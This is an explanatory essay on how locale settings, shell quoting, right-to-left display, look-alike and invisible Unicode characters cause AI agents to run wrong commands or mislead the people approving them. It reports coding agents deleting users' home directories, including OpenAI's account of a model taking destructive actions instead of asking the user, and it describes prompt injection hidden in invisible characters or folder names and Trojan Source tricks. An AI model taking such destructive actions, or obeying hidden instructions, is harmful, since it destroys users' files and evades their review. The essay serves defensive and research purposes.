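| Asterisk | the shell expands it | built-in commands expand it | each program expands it |

Many commands written for the wrong shell only produce an error. PowerShell on Windows, for example, rejects the usual Unix options for deleting a folder and its contents. The dangerous commands are those that are valid in both shells but do different things.

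Suppose an agent writes a command to delete 'my old notes.txt', with single quotes around the name. Bash treats this as one file name. The Windows Command Prompt treats single quotes as ordinary characters, so it splits the text at the spaces into three names, the second of which is "old". If the folder contains a file called "old", the command deletes it.

PowerShell's delete command treats square brackets as a wildcard even inside quotation marks, so an instruction to delete "report[1].txt" removes report1.txt instead. Browsers and mail programs sometimes add bracketed numbers to the names of downloaded files. An agent can avoid the error by using the `-LiteralPath` option.

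PowerShell accepts curly apostrophes as quotation marks, so the apostrophe in a French file name such as "l’été" ends a single-quoted string early, though the same text is safe in Bash. The leftover quotation mark usually causes an error, but the name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to suspect the apostrophe.

Unix tools can also behave unexpectedly on Windows. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, lists a case where Claude Code used the Unix delete command on a folder that contained junctions, which are Windows links to other folders. The command followed the links and wiped the user's profile. On Linux, the same command removes a link without deleting the linked folder's contents. This is weaker evidence than a full log would be, because yurukusa gives only a short summary and makes a tool that blocks such commands.

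### Backslashes, yen signs and won signs

The backslash causes trouble because Windows uses it to separate folders, while Bash, JSON and most programming languages use it to mark special characters. If a model doesn't double the backslash when it writes a Windows path in a JSON tool call, the first letter of the folder's name determines whether the mistake is visible. C:\temp reaches the tool as "C:", a tab and "emp", because \t means a tab in JSON. C:\Users produces an error, because \U has no meaning in JSON.

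Older Japanese and Korean character sets put the yen sign and the won sign, respectively, where ASCII has the backslash. Many Japanese and Korean fonts on Windows still draw the backslash that way, so a Japanese user may see C:¥work. If the user copies that path, the agent receives a normal backslash and the path works.

Unicode also has real yen and won signs with their own code points. A user who types the path on a Japanese Mac keyboard may enter the real yen sign, and an agent that reads the path from a screenshot can judge the character only by its shape. Windows treats the real sign as an ordinary character in a file name, so a command to read "logs¥old" will fail, and a command to write to it will create one file with that name instead of a file "old" in the folder "logs". Conversely, when Windows converts text to its older Japanese encoding, the best-fit mapping can turn the yen sign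 in a price into a backslash.

In Shift-JIS, an older Japanese encoding, some two-byte characters, such as 表 ("table"), have the ASCII backslash as their second byte. A program that processes the text byte by byte can mistake that byte for an escape character or a folder separator.

### One command under several locales

On Unix systems, a program finds its locale in environment variables. LANG sets the general default, variables such as LC_NUMERIC and LC_TIME set individual categories, and LC_ALL overrides them all. An agent's shell normally inherits these variables from the session that started it, so the user's regional settings affect how the agent's commands behave.

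The manual page for GNU's sort program (2026) warns that "the locale specified by the environment affects sort order". With LC_ALL set to C, a minimal locale without regional rules, sort puts all capital letters before all lowercase letters. Most other locales use an order closer to that of a dictionary.

Locale settings also affect numeric sorting. A bug report to GNU (2021) describes a comma-separated file with two rows, one starting with "1" and the other with "0,9". The user asked for numeric order, but under American settings sort put the 1 first because it skipped the comma as a thousands separator and treated "0,9" as 9. Another of sort's numeric modes stopped at the comma and gave the expected order. The user's command contributed to the error because it didn't limit the comparison to the first column, but sort gave no warning unless its debugging option was on.

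Other commands respond to locale in different ways:

- **Decimal marks.** Under German settings, Bash's built-in printf commonly rejects 3.14 as an invalid number and prints 3,00, because it stops reading at the period. GNU's separate program of the same name accepts 3.14 and prints 3,14.
- **Letter ranges.** In older versions of Bash, a wildcard for names starting with a to z can also match capitals, so a command to delete files with lower-case names may remove README. In Estonian, z comes before t, and the range can miss names starting with t, u or v.
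- **Messages and months.** A German system reports a missing file as "Datei oder Verzeichnis nicht gefunden" and shortens December to "Dez". A script that searches for the English error message or for "Dec" finds nothing.
- **Account names.** Windows has a built-in group named "Everyone", which a German installation calls "Jeder". A command that changes permissions for "Everyone" fails there.

If a model writes a script that counts errors by searching for English words, the script will report zero errors when the messages are in German, even though the model itself can probably read them.

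Localized folder names can mislead agents. German Windows displays a folder as "Benutzer", but its path on disk is still "Users". German Linux desktops often name the desktop folder "Schreibtisch" on disk too. If an agent on such a system saves a file to "Desktop" with a tool that creates missing folders, the save succeeds, but the file doesn't appear on the user's desktop.

### A correct command on a German machine

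Documented rules like these show how an agent could do harm with a command it learned correctly in training. The following sequence is reasoning, not an experimental result.

A user whose Linux machine is set to German asks an agent to free disk space by deleting the largest of three backups. The backup program always writes decimals with a period, as programming languages do, so it has saved the sizes in gigabytes as 1.25, 1.5 and 2.

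1. The agent writes a standard command that sorts the list by number and takes the last line. If most of the shell examples in its training came from machines with English settings, this command nearly always gave the right answer there.
2. The harness runs the command in a shell that has inherited the user's German locale.
3. GNU's sort treats the period as a thousands separator and skips it.
4. The backup of 1.25 gigabytes ends up last, and the agent deletes it.

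| Locale | How sort reads the sizes | Last line |
|---|---|---|
| American | 1.25, 1.5 and 2 | 2 |
| German | 125, 15 and 2 | 1.25 |

Nothing in this sequence produces an error. The agent might notice the mistake if it looked at all three sizes again, but even a careful agent would have no reason to if it sorted and deleted with a single command. A developer could also miss the fault in testing if the sizes were, for example, 1.25, 1.50 and 2.00, because `sort` would read them as 125, 150 and 200 and put them in the right order.

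A minimal pair for this case would change only the locale variable. It would separate an agent's ability to write the command from its ability to check the settings under which the command will run. Setting LC_ALL to C for this one command would restore the period as the decimal mark.

### The Turkish i

English has one letter i, with a dot in lower case and none in upper case. Turkish has two, one with a dot in both cases and one without. In a report to the makers of PHP, julien at palard dot fr (2014) explains that a small i becomes a capital İ with a dot, while the small dotless ı becomes the plain I. Software that applies Turkish rules to program code therefore changes names that should stay the same. It lowercases INFO to "ınfo", which a computer treats as a different word from "info".

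A programmer on a Turkish version of Windows describes the effect in *Android data class generating bug*. The build tools for an Android app should have generated a function for each property, but they skipped properties whose names began with i. Renaming "icon" to "myicon" solved the problem. Such tools usually form the function's name by capitalizing the property's first letter, and the Turkish rule would apply at that step. Another user suggested running the build under a different locale.

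These bugs are hard to find because the program works for almost everyone else. Coding Horror's *What’s Wrong With Turkey?* quotes the developer Rick Strahl, who needed three more bug reports from an online shop before noticing that every error came from a browser set to Turkish. In a discussion of *A years-long Turkish alphabet bug in the Kotlin compiler*, a Turkish speaker recalls that half of the Java and Python programs they installed never ran. The speaker eventually switched the whole system to English and then had to put up with American dates and paper sizes.

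Code that depends on the machine's locale is simple to fix once someone finds it. *Mining Fix Patterns for FindBugs Violations* (2017) gives an example from a widely used Java library for web requests, which converted a cookie's domain to lower case using the machine's default locale. The programmers fixed it by specifying the English locale in that line.

A harness's safety check could contain the same fault if it converts every path to lower case and compares it with the name of a protected folder, "private". On a Turkish machine, PRIVATE would become "prıvate", with a dotless ı, and the check would let the command through. Windows ignores case by its own fixed rules, so the command would still open the protected folder. This example is also inferred from the documented rule. Code that an agent writes carries a similar risk, because it will often convert case without a fixed locale if the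 examples the agent learned from did.

### How common internationalization bugs are

In the Portuguese-language undergraduate thesis *Análise e caracterização de issues de localização e internacionalização*, Mesquita (2025) classified just over 2,000 reports from 13 open-source projects, including Visual Studio Code and Notepad++. About 70% described real localization problems. The most common were missing translations (432 reports, roughly 30% of the real problems), followed by inaccurate translations.

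The third most common type was "input-output validation", in which a function stops working properly in a particular language. This type most closely matches the faults that would mislead an agent. It accounted for about 40% of the Chinese reports and took the longest to resolve on average. Mesquita attributes the delay to how specific these bugs are, since some occur only in one language and one situation.

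Another thesis, Felipe (2025), in *Detecting Localization and Internationalization Failures in Android Apps*, looked for faults directly instead of relying on reports. A program explored 50 open-source apps in up to seven locales and took 47,658 screenshots, which a tester then checked by hand. The tester found 41 failures in 12 of the apps:

| Failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Missing translation | 25 |
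| Misaligned right-to-left text | 7 |
| Wrong decimal format | 3 |
| Wrong date format | 2 |
| Overlapping elements | 2 |
| Spelling mistake | 1 |
| Inconsistent wording | 1 |

Only five of the 41 concern numbers or dates, and they come from two apps. The developers of one app rejected the report about dates because users can choose the format in the settings. That is reasonable for human users, but an agent that reads the screen can't assume the date follows the phone's locale.

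Screenshots also favor visible faults, since they can show a number in the wrong format but not that a program has misread a number someone entered. In *An Empirical Study of i18n Collateral Changes and Bugs in GUIs*, Escobar-Velásquez, Osorio-Riaño and colleagues found internationalization bugs in all 31 Android apps they tested, but they too concentrated on screen layout and untranslated text.

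*Large Language Models for Mobile GUI Text Input Generation* (2024) lists 37 faulty app screens. One is in the app Debitum, which crashed on amounts above 999 in locales that group digits with a space. A test with only small amounts would not have triggered the crash. The low counts for number and date formats are therefore weak evidence of how often software misreads what an agent enters.

### Two deletions of home directories

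The two best-known cases of agents deleting home directories show how much damage a short piece of shell syntax can do, but neither has a known link to a regional convention.

In December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped their Mac while cleaning up packages in an old project. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of the post, includes Claude's diagnosis based on the user's log, which Willison also quoted. According to this diagnosis, the agent had run a delete command that listed three project folders and then the home directory, written as `~/`.

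Some readers doubted the story in *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a Hacker News discussion that tamnd started. One commenter found it implausible that someone able to run such an agent would have no backup, and called the post "well-targeted outrage pork". Another found the general risk believable. They had seen Claude operate on a system file while it was supposedly restricted to one folder, because the path started in that folder and then moved up out of it through a series of double dots.

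Docker blames the incident on "a single trailing slash", but removing the slash would not have saved the files, because in Bash the tilde alone stands for the home directory. Docker also says the user asked the agent to delete test files, patches and plans, whereas the user's post mentions only cleaning up packages. Nobody has established why the agent added the fourth target, and Docker offers only guesses, such as that it copied a pattern from training examples.

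OpenAI has explained the second case. In a July 2026 statement that Willison quotes, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 deleting files. He said this most commonly happened when Codex had full access and ran without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to point HOME at a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

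News reports described this explanation imprecisely. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says at one point that the model "clears" the variable, which by itself would delete nothing. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* calls HOME a temporary directory variable, although it normally points to the user's permanent files.

Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but shell rules suggest how such a mistake could happen. Some harnesses start a new shell for each tool call, so if the agent changes HOME in one call and deletes the directory in the next, HOME will have its original value again. Even within one line, Bash fills in the old value if the new one is set only for that command. In PowerShell, HOME is read-only, so an attempt to change it fails, and by default the script continues after the error. In any of these cases, a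 command meant to remove a temporary folder could delete the home directory instead, but it is unknown which of them occurred, if any.

Syntax was probably not the only cause. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's documentation describes the model looking for alternatives and taking destructive actions instead of asking the user, and that instructions to be persistent make this worse. According to Techzine, OpenAI responded by changing the instructions that Codex gives the model, steering users toward safer permission settings, and adding safeguards.

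A person who approves commands may also miss the danger. Walker, a developer who commented on the Claude Code case, remarked that the first half of the command looks fine. As with the bookkeeper's payment, approval usually comes too early. The reviewer sees a tilde and a slash, before the shell expands them into the path to all of the user's files and passes it to the delete program.

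## Right-to-left text

When a command contains Hebrew or Arabic, the person approving it may see its parts in a different order from the one the shell reads. Computers store these scripts in reading order, so the first letter of a Hebrew word comes first in the file, but the screen shows it on the right.

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but numbers within them run from left to right, as do the English names and commands that people quote. Software therefore needs rules for arranging a mixed line. The Unicode Consortium (2026) publishes these rules as the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm in UAX 9, an annex to the Unicode Standard. The current version dates from September 2026.

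### How the algorithm arranges a line

The algorithm gives each character a directional type. Letters have a "strong" direction, which is left to right for Latin and right to left for Hebrew and Arabic. Most digits are "weak": they keep their own left-to-right order, but the surrounding text affects where the number goes. Spaces and many punctuation marks are neutral. The algorithm then works roughly as follows:

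1. It takes the direction of the paragraph from the first strong character, unless the program has set one.
2. It gives each character a level, which is even for left-to-right text and odd for right-to-left text.
3. It gives a neutral character the direction of its neighbors if they agree, and otherwise the direction of the paragraph.
4. Starting with the highest level, it reverses each run of characters at that level or above, and continues down to the lowest odd level.

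In the path projects/ARCHIVE/DRAFTS/notes.txt, capitals stand for Hebrew letters, a convention that UAX 9 also uses. The first strong character is the Latin "p", so the paragraph runs from left to right.

| Part of the path | Level |
|---|---|
| projects/ | 0 |
| ARCHIVE/DRAFTS | 1 |
| /notes.txt | 0 |

The middle slash has Hebrew on both sides, so it joins the two names into one run. The algorithm reverses the whole run, and the screen shows:

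projects/STFARD/EVIHCRA/notes.txt

The folders have swapped places. Someone who reads the path from left to right will think "archive" is inside "drafts", when the reverse is true. Someone who reads the Hebrew part from right to left will get the order right, but nothing on the screen shows which reading is correct. If the program sets the paragraph to run from right to left, the same path appears as notes.txt/STFARD/EVIHCRA/projects, which is correct when read from right to left throughout.

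The display order of a number range depends on the script of the word before it. "5-10" stays as typed after a Hebrew word but appears as 10-5 after an Arabic word, because the algorithm treats the hyphen as part of the number only in Hebrew text. An Arabic reader, reading from right to left, still sees five to ten. The date 2026-04-03 appears as 03-04-2026 in Arabic text for the same reason.

### Which order an agent works from

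A model that works from text receives the characters in their stored order, as do the shell and the file system. The screen's display order therefore can't make the model confuse the two Hebrew folders, but it can mislead the person who approves the model's command. Suppose the project also has an "archive" folder inside a separate "drafts" folder, and the user wants to delete that "archive" folder. If the agent mistakenly proposes to delete projects/ARCHIVE/DRAFTS, the approval screen shows a path that looks like the right one. Unlike the bookkeeper's payment, this command doesn't change after approval, and the user sees every character of it, but in a misleading order.

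Agents that work from screenshots have the opposite problem, because they see only the displayed order. If such an agent reads the Arabic date as 03-04-2026 and copies it into a form that expects the month first, it books 4 March instead of 3 April. An agent that reads the page's underlying text gets 2026-04-03, which is unambiguous.

The stored order is not always the reading order, however. Some software saves text in "visual order", the order in which it appears on the screen. *Explicit mode, level 2*, part of a recommendation for terminal programs, describes a mode in which the terminal receives text that another program has already put in visual order. Unless the terminal restores the reading order when a user copies the text, the right-to-left parts come out reversed, and searches in Arabic fail. PDF files can cause the same problem because they record where each letter goes on the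 page but not necessarily the reading order. A program that collects the letters from left to right will extract Hebrew words backward.

A model given this text still receives it in stored order, but with the words backward. The error is easy to notice, and a capable model may well work out the meaning. Reversing the whole line to repair it could do more harm. Digits already run from left to right, so the reversal restores the Hebrew but turns 125 into 521. An agent paying an invoice from the repaired text would have no obvious reason to doubt the amount. This example follows from the rules and is not a documented incident.

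### Trojan Source

The algorithm's default order is sometimes wrong. For example, an exclamation mark at the end of a Hebrew quotation can appear on the wrong side when the rest of the sentence is in English. Unicode therefore has twelve invisible direction controls. Some act like a letter with a strong direction, while others set the direction of a whole stretch of text. The most powerful ones, called overrides, force every character in the stretch to run one way. The Unicode Consortium advises avoiding overrides wherever possible because of security concerns.

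Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* showed that direction controls can make the source code a human reviewer sees differ from what a compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, processes. This matters because important open-source projects rely on people reading all new code to catch malicious contributions, according to the announcement of the work, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021).

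Most programming languages reject bidirectional control characters in the middle of code but allow them in comments and quoted strings. On the screen, however, their effect can continue past the end of the comment to the end of the line and rearrange real code. An attacker can choose the characters so that the rearranged line also looks like valid code. A reviewer may then see a security check that the compiler treats as part of a comment.

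The attack worked in all twelve languages that Boucher and Anderson tested, including Python, SQL and Bash. It doesn't require any Hebrew or Arabic text. The controls usually survive copying and pasting, so a programmer could copy them from a website without knowing it.

A model reading such code receives the characters in their real order, as a compiler does, along with the control characters if the harness and tokenizer preserve them. It could therefore in principle catch something a human reviewer would miss. But a user who checks the agent's work on screen sees the characters in a different order from the one the model received.

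To look for real attacks, GitHub searched more than a billion public code changes from January to mid-October 2021 for improperly closed text-direction controls. It found 7,444, of which 98.8% were false positives, including malformed strings in right-to-left languages and file paths that began with a control. The remaining 1.2% included deliberately obscured JavaScript and experiments by two recipients of the confidential warning, but Boucher and Anderson describe no confirmed attack on a software project.

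Accidental controls are therefore probably the more common problem for agents. If a user pastes a path that starts with an invisible control and the agent copies it exactly, the file system will look for a name that includes the control and most likely find nothing. UAX 9 says software should ignore these characters when it compares text, but ordinary comparisons often don't.

### How compilers and code hosts responded

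Boucher and Anderson began warning the makers of affected software on 25 July 2021 and gave them 99 days before publication. All 19 companies and organizations they contacted confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch. Some closed the report immediately because it didn't match a familiar type of vulnerability.

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust | the compiler reports an error |
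| GCC, a compiler for C and C++ | the compiler warns by default |
| LLVM, another compiler project | a separate checking tool looks for the problem; the compiler does not, to save time |
| Java | none; its developers consider this a matter for code editors |
| GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab | their websites reveal the controls |
| Visual Studio Code | the editor shows the controls by default |
| Emacs | the editor highlights suspicious uses |

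Opponents of compiler checks argued that a compiler's job is to compile code and that separate tools should find vulnerabilities. Boucher and Anderson replied that compilers already warn about other well-known dangers and that a check in the compiler protects the most people. In *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, they recommend that language specifications forbid unclosed controls in comments and strings. This would still allow legitimate uses, since a properly closed control can't rearrange the code outside the comment.

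### Unicode's guidance on source code

The Unicode Consortium set up a group on source code in 2021. Honermann's *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS* (2022) reports that the Consortium had recently published a first draft of its guidance, UTS 55. The second version, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), covers accidental misreadings as well as attacks and recommends against simply banning direction controls.

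One reason is that code can mislead without them. The Unicode Consortium (2025) gives the example of a program that tests whether x plus a variable with a Hebrew name equals 1. With capitals for Hebrew again:

- stored: x + TAV == 1
- displayed: x + 1 == VAT

The displayed line seems to compare x + 1 with the variable. It contains no control characters, so banning or filtering them would not catch it.

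UTS 55 instead recommends that editors display code according to its structure. The editor divides each line into pieces, such as names, operators and numbers, and lays them out in one direction. It applies the bidirectional algorithm only inside each piece, so the comparison appears as x + VAT == 1. Visual Studio Code has done almost exactly this since version 1.66. The Unicode Consortium recommends the same method for web addresses. It would also work for the Hebrew path, which would appear as projects/EVIHCRA/STFARD/notes.txt, with the folders in the right order.

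This matters for agents that translate software. In another example from UTS 55, translating an error message and a variable name into Hebrew splits the message on the screen and makes a function's arguments appear in the wrong order. A reviewer using a plain text display might reject an agent's correct edit or break it by trying to fix it.

This approach works only in programs that parse the code they display. Programmers also read code in terminals, emails and error messages, where it usually isn't parsed. For these places, UTS 55 recommends tools that automatically remove unnecessary controls and insert the right ones. This conflicts with stricter checks such as Debian's *unicode-trojan*, which scans software packages and flags even the simple direction marks that such tools would insert.

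### What current interfaces reveal

Code hosts now reveal direction controls fairly consistently. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced a banner on affected files and advised users to inspect them in an editor that shows the characters. GitHub (2025) announced a broader warning for hidden Unicode text, which it says can be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI". Atlassian highlights direction controls in Bitbucket and also in Jira and Confluence, where people write tasks and documents that an agent may later read.

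Agent interfaces are less consistent in showing direction controls. *Security*, a change to the open-source agent OpenClaw, shows invisible format characters as visible codes when a user approves a command. Unicode classes direction controls as format characters, so the change should reveal them too, although its description mentions only zero-width characters. A change to the coding agent Crush, *fix(tui): escape control characters in tool call content*, replaces control characters with visible symbols. It probably doesn't cover direction controls, because Unicode has such symbols only for older control characters like the tab.

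Neither change would fix the display of the Hebrew path, which contains no invisible characters. An interface would have to display the folders in order, as UTS 55 recommends for code, or list them separately.

Simple filters in the harness may also miss the controls. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) includes Trojan Source among the attacks that fixed lists of forbidden patterns fail to catch. The lists miss it because they leave out the relevant characters. A program can easily search for twelve known characters, but it is harder to decide which of them are legitimate.

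Direction controls can also reach the model through text that people don't usually think of as input, such as a folder name. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), a security advisory, reports that the agent put the name of its working folder into the model's instructions without cleaning it. A folder name containing line breaks, direction controls or zero-width characters could therefore carry an attacker's instructions. Line breaks are probably the greater risk, because they can make the name look like a separate instruction to the model. Direction controls don't change the order in which the model receives the text, but they could help hide the instructions from a person.

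### Whether text direction causes agents to fail

No study seems to isolate text direction as a cause of agent failures, though one may exist. Lower scores in Arabic or Hebrew, including on tool calls, don't show that direction is the cause. A text-only model receives Hebrew in reading order, as it does English, so limited training text or tokenization is a likelier cause, as with Greek.

The closest experiment is *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tested how well GPT models understand code after four kinds of barely visible change. In one, the researchers stored text backward and added overrides so that it looked normal on the screen. This tests whether a model can read reversed text with overrides around it. People who write Hebrew or Arabic don't produce such text, and the models answered questions about code rather than acting as agents.

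A minimal pair would be easy to build for an agent that works from screenshots. Both screenshots would show the same Hebrew path, one with the default display and one with the folders kept in order. Researchers could also show people the same two screenshots to measure how often they approve the wrong command.

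## Look-alike and invisible characters

Two file names can look identical on screen but contain different characters. One name may use a letter from another alphabet or include an extra character that takes up no space.

Characters that look alike but have different code points, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "o", are called homoglyphs. Russian and Greek letters need their own code points even where they look like Latin ones, so that software can sort them and change their case correctly. For example, a capital Greek beta looks like a Latin B, but its lower-case form is β.

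An invisible character has a code point but no shape, though it may change how its neighbors look. Persian uses a "non-joiner" to keep two letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of a Persian word that means "names" without this character and "a letter" with it. The Malayalam word for an eyewitness is misspelled without the non-joiner. A joiner has the opposite effect, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs one to give its first syllable the right shape. Joiners also combine several emoji into one, such as a family.

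### How they enter text by accident

On the usual Russian keyboard layout, the Cyrillic letter that looks like "c" is on the same key as the Latin "c". If a Russian speaker names a file "Appendix C" in Russian and forgets to switch layouts for the last letter, the whole name will be in Cyrillic. A colleague who does switch will type a name that looks the same but doesn't match.

Persian keyboards can produce the non-joiner, and a typist may not notice an extra one at the end of a word, where it usually has no visible effect. Text copied from web pages can also contain invisible break points, which some pages put into long words and addresses so that they wrap neatly. Software that reads scanned documents identifies letters largely by shape, so it can choose a letter from the wrong alphabet when a text mixes Russian and English.

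Mail systems add invisible characters too. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a search of email handled by Microsoft for one rarely used group of these characters. The first version of the search kept matching the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain them. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining hits were harmless traces of security gateways and mail providers, or messages that researchers were forwarding or testing.

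### Unicode's security guidance

The Unicode Consortium has published two main documents on these risks. The older one, UTR 36, describes the problems. *Proposed Update Unicode Technical Report #36* (2012) lists deceptive names that mix scripts, deceptive names within one script, and misleading numbers. The Consortium stopped maintaining UTR 36 in 2014, and its notice on *Unicode Security Considerations* warns that some of the advice may conflict with newer standards or mislead readers.

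UTS 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, provides tests and data for finding such problems. It deals mainly with identifiers, which are names for one particular thing, such as a user name or a web address. Characters it excludes from identifiers are still acceptable in ordinary text. A harness that applied these rules would therefore have to treat the fields of a tool call differently. For example, it might check an email's recipient address strictly but leave the body alone.

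The Bengali digit four looks like an 8, so a person approving a payment could see twice the real amount. UTS 39 includes a check for numbers that mix digits from different scripts, but a Bengali four by itself would pass.

### The skeleton comparison

To find names that look alike, UTS 39 converts each name into a "skeleton" and compares the results:

X and Y are confusable if and only if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

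The conversion relies on a table that assigns characters of similar shape to a common "prototype". According to paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the table has about 6,565 entries. The English word "cop" and the Russian word for litter, pronounced "sor", look the same in lower case. The comparison works as follows:

1. Split accented letters into a letter and an accent. Neither word has any.
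2. Remove invisible characters that programs can normally ignore. Neither word has any of these either.
3. Replace each character with its prototype. The Latin letters stay the same, and the three Cyrillic letters become the Latin c, o and p.
4. Split accented letters again, in case the third step introduced new ones. Nothing changes.

Both skeletons are "cop", so the words are confusable. For names with right-to-left letters, the software first arranges the characters in display order.

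A match doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive, because the test can match real words that a careful reader could tell apart. The prototype of "m" is "r" followed by "n", so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton, "rnodern". The Turkish words kir ("dirt") and kır ("countryside") match because the two forms of i look the same under an accent. The Persian words for "names" and "a letter" look different in print, but they match because the test's second step removes the non-joiner.

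The Unicode Consortium accepts these excess matches to keep the test simple and fast, but warns against using skeletons to normalize names. A harness could use skeletons to warn the user that a folder contains two similar names. But if it replaced the names with their skeletons, an agent asked to open modem.txt would look for rnodern.txt. NFKC, by contrast, finds too few matches, because it doesn't merge look-alikes from different scripts.

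### Restriction levels and what they miss

UTS 39 also grades names by the mixture of scripts they contain. Each level allows everything in the levels above it in this table:

| Level | What a name may contain |
|---|---|
| ASCII-only | unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation |
| Single script | characters from one script |
| Highly restrictive | Latin together with the Chinese, Japanese or Korean scripts |
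| Moderately restrictive | Latin together with one other common script, except Cyrillic and Greek |
| Minimally restrictive | any mixture of scripts |
| Unrestricted | characters outside the permitted set as well |

Cyrillic and Greek are exceptions because they share so many shapes with Latin. But the levels don't catch a name written entirely in look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope", which can be written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes and so passes as a single script. Digits don't belong to any one script, so "Circ1e", with a 1 in place of the l, passes even the strictest level.

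The levels give the wrong result for the Russian appendix. Its correct name contains a Latin C, so it mixes Cyrillic and Latin and rates only "minimally restrictive". The mistaken name is all Cyrillic and passes as a single script. A harness that rejected mixed-script names would block the right file and accept the wrong one.

Another test checks whether a name has a look-alike in another script. The Consortium warns that this test will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic names, and suggests considering the context. For example, a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is normal in a web address with a Cyrillic ending but suspicious before ".com".

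### Bad Characters

The best-known experiments with such characters on language software predate today's agents. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether changes that people can't see would disrupt systems for translation and other language tasks. The changes used invisible characters, look-alike characters (homoglyphs), and characters that reorder or delete text. An automated search chose the changes using only the system's output, and a fixed limit kept their number small.

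A single change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable systems, and three made most of them useless. The attacks worked on commercial products from Microsoft and Google and on open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. Boucher and colleagues concluded that language systems need to clean their input as carefully as other software does.

*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same method against fact-checking systems and explains why it worked. The models had no tokens for the unusual characters, so the tokenizer replaced the affected words with a marker for unknown text or split them into the wrong pieces. The attack's search often altered names and main verbs, which mattered most to the claim. Search engines had a similar weakness. *Boosting Big Brother*, by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, showed that unusual encodings of the same visible text could control which results Google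 and Bing returned for particular queries.

These results don't carry over directly to current agents. Many newer tokenizers work on bytes, so a look-alike no longer becomes an unknown word. But older and smaller models are still used as filters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. When look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, the detector missed 13% of the AI-written samples. It missed 41% when they replaced 20% of the characters, and no more at 30%. A harness that screened incoming text with a similar filter could miss altered text even if the agent's main model interpreted it correctly.

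### Tests on newer models

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tried a much more extreme version on newer models. They were looking for a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they added one or more invisible characters after every visible one. The test questions included school mathematics problems:

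| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| One | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

Larger models generally handled the altered text better than smaller ones from the same family, and Llama models could hardly read it. Asterisks in the same places did far more damage than a single kind of invisible character repeated throughout, so being invisible didn't make the characters especially harmful.

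Many of the errors came from misreading the question. When an invisible character followed each visible one, Qwen without extended reasoning often wrote out a clean copy of the problem before solving it. It got 93% of the answers right when the copy was accurate and 28% when it contained mistakes. The problems it copied accurately may also have been easier, so misreading may not explain the whole gap. An instruction to remove the extra characters raised the accuracy of the version with extended reasoning from 57.5% to 72.8%.

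A single invisible character disturbs the text far less, and a strong model would probably still understand the request. The greater danger is that an agent may not copy a name exactly. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognize many look-alikes and replace them with the ordinary character, but not all. Gemini, for example, didn't recognize a variant of the digit 7.

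In a file path, such a replacement can be as harmful as converting a full-width digit. If the Russian speaker asks the agent to delete the all-Cyrillic "Appendix C" and the agent writes a Latin C, it will delete the colleague's file instead. Neither study tested agents copying names like this into a tool call.

### Why a model can read what a person cannot see

Most programs don't display certain characters, but software that reads the underlying text still receives them. Unless the harness removes them, the model processes them along with the visible words.

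Some invisible characters correspond to ordinary letters and were originally meant for labeling the language of a text. A model that has learned the correspondence can read a sentence made of them while a person sees a blank space. An agent that works from screenshots would not see the sentence either. Whether the characters are invisible depends on the program. In the comments on Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), some readers reported seeing them on their machines, and one suggested that all programs should display them as gibberish.

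This matters because of prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions for a model into material the model will read, such as an email. If the user can't see the instructions, checking the email before giving it to the agent doesn't help. Whether the agent obeys depends on the model, its permissions and the harness's safeguards.

### Split words in phishing emails

Attackers have long used invisible characters against filters rather than models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes phishing emails from late 2018 that got past Microsoft's checks with invisible characters inside malicious web addresses. In October 2025, Ullrich of the SANS Internet Storm Center called the trick "quite common" in the body of emails.

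The campaign Microsoft described in September 2026 was unusually large. The company's search found about 21,000 messages with the rare invisible characters on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages offered business loans and credit, and the characters split words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the whole word wouldn't find it. Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February and dropped sharply after 15 May. The campaign nearly stopped at weekends.

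In the messages Microsoft examined, the characters contained no instructions for an AI assistant, so the campaign is not evidence of an attack on agents. The campaign may not have evaded many filters either. Microsoft reports that protections that didn't depend on finding the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service the senders used, said its moderation system classified the messages the same way with and without the characters.

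Other channels don't necessarily filter these characters out. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible characters and look-alikes survived delivery by text message and displayed normally on Android phones and iPhones, but a direction control did not survive delivery. An agent that reads a user's texts could therefore receive invisible characters and look-alikes unchanged.

### Invoices addressed to email agents

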